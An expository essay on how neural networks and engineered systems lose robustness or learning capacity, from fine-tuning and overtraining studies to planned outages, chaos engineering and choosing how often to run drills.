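Andreassen and colleagues also tested whether forgetting explained the loss of robustness. When they fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10 after pretraining it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures back in, accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than without them. This counts against disuse as the explanation.

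### How fine-tuning can distort useful features

Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture into features, which are numbers that describe its content. The last layer, called the head, turns the features into an answer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer, while linear probing trains only the head.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that full fine-tuning can damage good features in a simple network. For example, suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has produced exactly that feature. The head multiplies the feature by $v$, which starts at zero. $x_2$ happens to be zero in all the fine-tuning data.

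Linear probing raises $v$ to 1, which makes the answers right for every input. Full fine-tuning raises both $v$ and the feature's weight on $x_1$ until their product is 1, which happens when $v$ is about 0.79 and the weight is about 1.27. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1 because the data contain no information about it. The network now computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, so its answers are correct on the training data but 21% too low on an input that contains only $x_2$.

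To see whether real networks behave this way, Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs:

| Method | Average ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The combined method works because the head is already close to right when the features start to change, so they don't have to change much. Stopping full fine-tuning early didn't close the gap with linear probing. Full fine-tuning did better on two of the ten shifts, including CIFAR-10.1, but in both the new images closely resembled the old ones.

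The proposed mechanism has weaker support than the accuracy results. In the small example, training changes how the network processes familiar inputs but not unfamiliar ones. In a real network that Kumar and colleagues measured, training moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of shifted images.

The accuracy results don't hold everywhere either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods on six kinds of image and found the reverse. Full fine-tuning was the most robust under shift (73%) and linear probing the least (61%). The theory allows for this, because it predicts harm only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. In Kumar's own experiments, full fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are weaker.

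Both papers compare ways of fine-tuning, so they can't show that a model lost an ability. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) compares the same model before and after fine-tuning. The model reconstructs medical scans from incomplete measurements, and it had trained on a varied mixture of scans. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of it, each on one of four new datasets. Each copy improved on its own dataset but did worse than the original on all the others, including three that neither version had trained on.

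### Language models that train for too long

Language models can become fragile even when their training data stay varied. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took several published copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy with the most training, on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), performed best. After fine-tuning, it did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

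Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They trace it to a growing sensitivity to any change in the weights, including random noise. (This is different from sensitivity to evidence of change, which can help a system recover.) In a simplified two-layer network of width $d$, learning a new pattern of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ of error. But it also gives noise another way to do damage. If the noise in each weight has size $\gamma$, the extra damage is

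$$2d\gamma^2\sigma$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 0.8 removes 0.64 of error and adds 0.40 of damage, so the pattern is worth learning. Learning a pattern of strength 0.2 removes only 0.04 of error and adds 0.10 of damage. Networks of this type learn the strong patterns first, so training eventually reaches weak patterns that improve the network only if nothing disturbs its weights.

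Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline after up to 3 trillion tokens. Several papers from 2026 confirm the effect in smaller models but dispute that the number of tokens causes it.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining because this improves the pretrained model. The reduction also tends to leave the model at a sharper minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the error more. In two models whose learning rate had stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed level until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this timing doesn't prove causation.

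Springer's group had partly anticipated this objection by also training small models from scratch and reducing the learning rate to zero in every run. The longer runs still produced more fragile models. But those runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the number of tokens may not be what made the models fragile.

An experiment that changes the learning rate directly is more informative. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters without ever reducing the learning rate. Before fine-tuning, these models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models trained with a falling rate. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above them.

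Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reduced sharpness in a different way. Their method tests each update at a nearby point where the error is higher, which steers the model towards weights that tolerate small changes. For a fine-tuning change of length $\|\Delta\|$, they estimate the forgetting as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

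where $\kappa$ is the sharpness in the direction of the change. Moving the weights twice as far causes four times the forgetting, and doubling the sharpness doubles it. In a model with 60 million parameters and very long pretraining, fine-tuning on computer code raised the error on general text by 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 without it. Ordinary models grew more fragile with longer training, while those trained this way kept improving over the same range.

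*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that overtraining did less damage when the data changed gradually between pretraining and fine-tuning, or when some pretraining examples stayed in the mix throughout. Long pretraining therefore doesn't have to make a model fragile. Since the data stayed broad until fine-tuning began, the fragility can't have come from too little exposure during pretraining.

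### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Besides catastrophic forgetting, a network can suffer a loss of network plasticity, which means that it gets worse at learning from new data.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart a different pair of picture types, such as cats and houses. On the early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

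Dohare and colleagues found two changes inside the networks that can slow learning. Many units had gone dormant, meaning they almost never produced output. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, training does not correct it, and it stays at zero. The weights had also grown. A correction of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

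Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, describe dormant units and duplicated units as traps that ordinary training can't escape. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical corrections, so they stay identical.

Random changes can break both traps. Dohare's group used a method called continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of little-used units to random weights at each step, and the networks kept learning indefinitely. Penalising large weights also helped. On another test, a network learned 100 categories of image five at a time. Its final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch, but resetting units removed the gap.

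This evidence counts against the claim that sheltered systems lose their ability to recover. These networks went through thousands of changes, which reduced their ability to learn, much as heavy fishing weakened Lake Michigan's trout stock. Unlike a fish stock, though, a network with frozen weights can't recover during a pause in training.

The pace of change also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity was less of a problem when one task blended into the next. Most earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly, so they may exaggerate the risk where conditions change slowly.

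### Can it happen without any change?

One of Dohare's experiments suggests it can. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps, and its performance got worse with each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing every time.

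The robot's data changed with the way it walked, even though its world was constant. A language model trained on a fixed mixture of text is a cleaner test.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. More training on the other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually slowed them down. The slowdown began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters.

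They then gave the three smallest models all eight languages mixed together, so that the data never changed. These models also declined, but later. The largest of the three, with 27 million parameters, took 475 billion tokens to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on one language at a time. Changing the data therefore sped up the decline but wasn't necessary for it.

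Larger models last longer. For a model with $P$ parameters, not counting those that store its vocabulary, the estimated number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins is

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

According to the formula, a model ten times as large can train about 6.7 times as long before the effect begins. The formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion parameters, and about 10 trillion tokens for one with 8 billion. Llama-3-8B was trained on more than that, 15 trillion tokens. But the largest model used to derive the formula had only 314 million parameters, so these are long extrapolations. The effect was also fairly small, and the researchers had to run extra tests to find when it began.

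The cause is unclear. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer were dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which was among those that deteriorated most, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. Changes in average weight size didn't consistently match the decline either.

### A bad start from half the data

Too little variety can also damage later learning. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image network on a random half of a dataset, then on the whole of it. They compared it with a network that had the whole dataset from the start. Both ended up fitting their training images equally well, but they differed on new ones:

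| Images and training method | Whole dataset from the start | Half the dataset first |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Adam is a popular training method that adjusts the step size for each weight. The network that began with half the data had more training in total but did worse on three of these four tests and no better on the other. A few passes through the first half were enough to cause damage, and the final gap was larger when the first stage contained less data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new data from those, like these, that fit it but generalise badly.

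Ash and Adams remedied this by shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before the second stage. Some settings of the step size and batch size also closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the weights showed little trace of the first stage.

This result comes closer to showing harm from low exposure than the experiments with changing tasks do. An untrained network could reach 56.2% accuracy, but one that had first trained on less varied data could reach only 51.7% with the same method. However, both halves of the data contained the same kinds of image, so the experiment didn't test how either network would cope with a new kind.

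### Models that adapt until they collapse

Most deployed networks have fixed weights, but some keep adjusting to new conditions during use. These networks usually have no correct answers to learn from, so a common method trains them to be more confident in their own predictions. This helps when a prediction is right but reinforces the error when it is wrong. For example, if a model gives a blurred picture of a cat a 60% probability of showing a dog, the update raises that probability.

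*RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) tested models that keep adapting to their input on very long streams of noisy images. Some adapted well at first and then collapsed, and their weights grew as they collapsed. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals gave 33.1% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for a method with built-in protection against collapse.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same problem for other kinds of shift, such as from photographs to drawings. It occurred even in methods that take their training labels from a running average of the model's past weights, which should make the labels steadier. In *CTTA-T* (2025), every existing method tested on text models got worse over long sequences of tasks, which the paper attributes to the accumulation of wrong labels.

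Collapse isn't inevitable, at least in shorter runs. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods on a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six kinds of image damage, and none collapsed. One method's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when a type of noise returned after 160 batches of other damage. But the stream was probably shorter than one of Press's tests, which used 750,000 images. Matching that total would have required nearly 3,000 images per batch.

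Regular resets also throw away useful learning, and accuracy drops after each one. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) therefore proposes resetting the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated, a sign that collapse is near, and resetting more layers when the risk of collapse seems greater.

These models lacked reliable feedback, much like adaptive controllers whose parameters drift. They were under constant disturbance, so lack of exposure didn't cause their collapse.

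### Too little variety, too much change or too much training?

| Case | Less exposure? | Capacity or sensitivity fell? | Did disuse cause it? | Worse against something new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreassen and colleagues, fine-tuned classifiers | Yes, narrower data | Effective robustness fell | Doubtful, since old data didn't preserve it | No, accuracy under shift rose |
| Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuned classifiers | Yes, narrower data | Lower than with frozen features | Learning from narrow data probably did | Yes on large shifts, but disputed |
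| MRI models | Yes, one dataset instead of many | Yes | Probably, but no comparison with varied training | Yes |
| Springer and colleagues, language models | No, broad data throughout pretraining | Yes, more fragile | No, long training or a falling learning rate | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| Dohare and colleagues, changing tasks | No, constant change | Yes, network plasticity | No, repeated change did | Yes, on new tasks |
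| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, mixed languages | No, the mixture stayed the same | Yes, network plasticity | No, length of training did | Yes, on a new language |
| Ash and Adams, half the data first | Yes, at first | Yes, generalisation | Probably, since less data did more harm | Not tested |
| Press and colleagues, adaptation during use | No, constant disturbance | Yes | No, learning from its own mistakes did | Not tested |

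The MRI models come closest to a full example. They were trained first on varied data and then on narrower data, and afterwards they did worse on scans that were new to both versions. To show that the narrower data caused this, the researchers would need to give another copy of the original model the same amount of extra training on varied scans. If that copy also got worse on unfamiliar scans, the extra training itself would be the more likely cause, as it seems to be in the language models that learned Vietnamese more slowly.

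## How can lost capacity be found and kept up without waiting for a disaster?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could test their language models by teaching Vietnamese to a copy of each, leaving the originals unchanged. Nobody can copy a hospital or a power grid, so finding out whether it can still recover means disturbing either the real system or a simulation of it.

Ordinary performance is a poor substitute for such a test, especially when a system has backups. Google's engineers once set up a system on five computers holding the same data, but misspelled the name of one. The other four ran the system without trouble, and the fifth looked healthy because it kept catching up with them. The system should have survived the loss of two computers but could survive the loss of only one. Years of normal running might not have exposed the problem, but switching off two computers would have. Here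 the capacity was missing from the start, but capacity lost later would have been just as hard to see.

### Dual control

Control engineers have studied the drawbacks of such tests since 1960, when Feldbaum introduced dual control. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that when a controller has incomplete information about its system, each action has to keep the system steady, which calls for caution, and also reveal how the system responds, which calls for probing. The controller has to probe enough to get that information without disrupting control too much. Machine-learning researchers describe much the same problem as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

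For example, suppose an input $u$ moves an output by $bu$, and $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A disturbance pushes the output from 0 to 6. The right correction is −6 if $b$ is 1 and −3 if $b$ is 2. If damage is the square of the remaining error, an input of −3.6 minimizes the average damage. It leaves an error of 2.4 if $b$ is 1 and −1.2 if $b$ is 2, for an average damage of 3.6.

Suppose the controller had tested an input of 0.5 during a calm period. The output would have moved by 0.5 or 1, with an average damage of 0.625, and the size of the movement would have revealed $b$. The controller could then have cancelled the disturbance completely. The test is worthwhile if the chance of such a disturbance is above 0.625/3.6, or about 17%. So the better a system is protected from disturbances, the harder a test is to justify, unless the test does very little damage or the disaster would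 do a great deal.

### Planned outages

Google's programs use a service called Chubby to coordinate their work, such as by choosing which computer is in charge of a task. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began to build services that couldn't work without it. In one system, hundreds of machines started recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes whenever control of Chubby passed from one of its computers to another. When Chubby did fail, many of the resulting outages were visible to the public.

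Google's engineers now take Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when real failures haven't already brought it below its target. A target of 99.99% availability, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of outage a quarter. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised. It also suggests slowing some requests, or designing a service to be no faster when few people are using it.

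Chubby's problem was mostly accumulated load, with dependencies building up like houses behind a levee. A planned outage exposes new dependencies soon after a team adds them. Some of these services had probably never been able to run without Chubby, so they had not lost that ability. Google gives no figures for how much the planned outages reduced later damage.

### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers also disable parts of a system to check that the rest can cope, which they call fault injection or chaos engineering. *Maelstrom*, a paper by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes how Facebook does this with entire data centres. Several times a week, software moves users' traffic out of a data centre as if it were failing, then moves it back. The engineers choose the data centre that has gone longest without a test and vary the time of day and the length of the test. Every quarter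 they run a harsher "storm test", which cuts a data centre off from the others completely.

The first tests covered only the web servers, took more than ten hours and ran into many interruptions. Later, the engineers could move all user traffic out of any data centre in under 40 minutes. Over about four years, they used the same software to limit the damage from more than 100 real outages.

Practice doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the engineers were also automating the process during those years. The early tests mainly uncovered things Facebook had never known, such as which services depended on which others. But its recovery plans could also go out of date, whether or not anyone used them, because the software they described kept changing. Testing a plan gives someone a reason to repair it, so how often to test depends on how fast the software changes.

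These tests use live traffic, so a careless one could disrupt the service for users. Veeraraghavan and colleagues expect users not to notice a test. If a test does have a noticeable effect, they work out why with the team responsible and test again after the fix.

A system can also pass a test because the test is weak. Google's engineers checked one of their fault-injection tests by leaving some known bugs in the code to see whether the test would find them. The test found them, which gave the engineers more reason to trust it when it found nothing.

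### Fallbacks that nobody uses

A fallback is a backup method that a program uses only when its usual method fails. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes one that made a failure far worse in about 2001. The company's website had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products. The database holding this information couldn't keep up with requests from the whole site, so each web server kept answers in a cache, which it could read quickly. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

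This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up and brought down the entire website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, the site would only have failed to show shipping speeds.

Regular tests of small failures, such as the loss of one cache, would have been falsely reassuring. If there had been 100 servers, one failed cache would have sent the database about 1% of the site's requests, which it could easily have handled. The database hadn't lost capacity through disuse, since it could never have handled the full load.

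Amazon now prefers to make the main method more reliable and have no fallback. When a service does need a second method, its engineers run both all the time and treat their answers as equally valid, for example by choosing between them at random. Doing this in 2001 would probably have exposed the problem on the first busy day.

People can forget how a fallback works even if its code stays the same. Amazon warns that by the time a bug in a fallback appears, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works. Google had a related problem when it needed to return a Chubby installation to an older version of its database. Nobody had documented the procedure properly, because nobody expected to use it. The operator, who had no experience of it, restored an old copy by mistake, and Google lost 15 hours of data. A rehearsal would have helped by teaching the operator a skill they had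 never had.

### Should AI systems improve under stress?

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety researchers should aim for systems that get better after unexpected events. They call such systems antifragile, a term from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. They also warn that a system's ability to handle the unforeseen can weaken unless new situations keep challenging it.

Their definition starts from the gap between two policies, or ways of acting. One is the policy that would really be best, $\pi^*$. The other is the policy that looks best according to the developers' current picture of the world, $\pi_t^\dagger$. If $V$ is how well a policy does in the real world, the gap after update $t$ is

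$$\Delta_t = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t^\dagger)$$

In simplified form, the regret after $T$ updates is the average gap so far:

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

The system is antifragile if $R(T)$ falls as $T$ grows, and fragile if it rises.

This average can keep falling while the system gets worse. Suppose the gaps after four updates are 10, 2, 4 and 5. The running average falls from 10 to 6, 5.3 and 5.25, so the system counts as antifragile, even though its gap has more than doubled since the second update. The formula also doesn't measure stress, so a system that improved because its developers bought more data would qualify even if it had never faced a shock.

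In practice, nobody knows the best possible policy. Jin and Lee allow a comparison with the best model of the world that developers can build, but that model may have the same blind spots as the system.

The evidence consists of examples rather than an experiment. These include vaccination, muscles that grow with exercise, and AI developers who search for a model's mistakes and then train it on them. The AI examples suggest that training on newly found failures helps. To support the claim about atrophy, researchers would need to show that a system left unchallenged got worse.

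Jin and Lee say that how to design antifragile methods is still an open problem. They recommend testing in simulations wherever possible and, when a live test is unavoidable, trying changes on a small group of users first.

### How much testing is too much?

Frequent small disturbances can also cause a collapse. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models an organisation that faces a stream of familiar problems, each of which its staff know how to solve. The model draws partly on the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. One crew had been dealing with a diversion, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages before their captain took off without clearance.

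In the model, unsolved problems pile up and cause stress. Some stress makes people work faster, but too much makes them slower and more likely to make mistakes. The organisation recovered after problems arrived at twice the normal rate for one minute, but it collapsed after a minute at 2.2 times the normal rate, even though the extra problems had stopped coming.

An invented formula shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose that when $P$ problems are waiting, people solve $P(40-P)/30$ of them a minute. If ten new ones arrive each minute, the backlog stays steady at 10. It would also stay steady at 30, but only if nothing disturbed it. With 29 waiting, people solve 10.6 a minute and the backlog shrinks. With 31 waiting, they solve only 9.3, so the backlog grows and slows them down further. The tipping point is therefore 30, and it gets closer as the workload rises:

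| New problems per minute | Normal backlog | Tipping point | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 12 | 13.7 | 26.3 | 12.6 |
| 13 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 6.3 |
| 13.3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If tests added three problems a minute to the usual ten, people would still solve them all, but about two-thirds of the safety margin would be gone.

The timing of tests matters as well as their number. When Rudolph and Repenning ran the model with a randomly varying arrival rate, the system did not collapse. When they doubled the variation but kept the same average, it collapsed after about an hour. Tests that come in clusters are therefore riskier than the same number spread evenly.

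Even stopping to think can cause a collapse. In the invented example, a crew facing 13 problems a minute would pass the tipping point if it stopped work for half a minute, because 6.5 more would pile up. At ten problems a minute, the same pause would be harmless. Rudolph and Repenning therefore advise people to question their rules when they have time to spare and follow them strictly when they don't. Teams on Everest, for example, often set a time at which everyone must turn back on summit day, and it is safer to debate that time at base camp than near the summit.

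This is an argument for testing during quiet periods. But Facebook runs some of its tests at busy times, since a test at a quiet hour can't show whether the remaining data centres could carry the heaviest traffic. Mild tests can also mislead people. A little more effort always works below the tipping point, so people may learn from these tests to try harder when they should be shedding work.

The model doesn't show how much exposure is best, because solving problems never makes its staff more skilled. The small model of decay had the opposite bias, because nothing in it wore out. Rudolph and Repenning also deliberately left out new kinds of problem, which may require stopping to think, which is dangerous under a heavy load.

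The tipping point depends on the assumption that rising stress first improves performance and then harms it. This idea, the Yerkes–Dodson law, came from experiments on mice, and psychologists dispute how widely it applies. Rudolph and Repenning argue that the evidence supports it for urgent tasks, but they didn't fit their model to measurements from a real organisation. They suggest a warning sign that researchers could check, which is that people solve problems faster as the backlog grows, then slow down while it is still growing. Anyone running a live test could stop it when people start to slow down.

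### A procedure for testing

An organisation could combine these ideas in four steps:

1. Choose disturbances unlike those people have already practised.
2. Measure how long recovery takes, and how this changes with the time since the last practice.
3. Repeat the tests before recovery has become unacceptably slow.
4. Stop adding tests when the next one would do more damage than it is likely to prevent.

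The following example uses invented numbers. A hospital's wards switch to paper records when its computers fail. Just after training, the wards take 20 minutes to return to safe working. Managers test some wards after six months and others after a year, because testing the same ward twice would give it extra practice. They use several unfamiliar failures, such as records that load normally but belong to the wrong patient. They use each failure equally often at both intervals so that they don't mistake a harder failure for lost skill. Recovery takes 30 minutes after six months and 45 after a year, so recovery time grows by 50% every six months.

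Suppose a real failure happens once every two years on average, and each drill restores the 20-minute recovery but does as much harm as two minutes of a real failure. If harm is proportional to recovery time and the decay continues at the same rate, the yearly totals are:

| Months between drills | Average recovery time (minutes) | Yearly harm from real failures | Yearly harm from drills | Total |
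|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | 25.0 | 1 | 26.0 |
| 12 | 31 | 15.4 | 2 | 17.4 |
| 6 | 25 | 12.3 | 4 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 22 | 11.1 | 8 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 21 | 10.3 | 24 | 34.3 |

A drill every six months is the best of these options. Compared with yearly drills, it prevents 3.1 more minutes of harm but adds two minutes of disruption. Drilling every three months instead would prevent only another 1.2 minutes of harm and add four more minutes of disruption.

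The best drill frequency depends on how well practice carries over to new failures. If drills helped with only half of real failures, moving from yearly to six-monthly drills would prevent about 1.5 minutes of harm instead of 3.1. That is less than the disruption the extra drills would cause, so yearly drills would be better.

To measure how much practice carries over to new failures, the managers could keep one kind of failure out of all the drills. They would then try it on some wards that had drilled regularly and some that hadn't, and compare recovery times. Each ward could take this test only once, because afterwards the failure would no longer be new to it.
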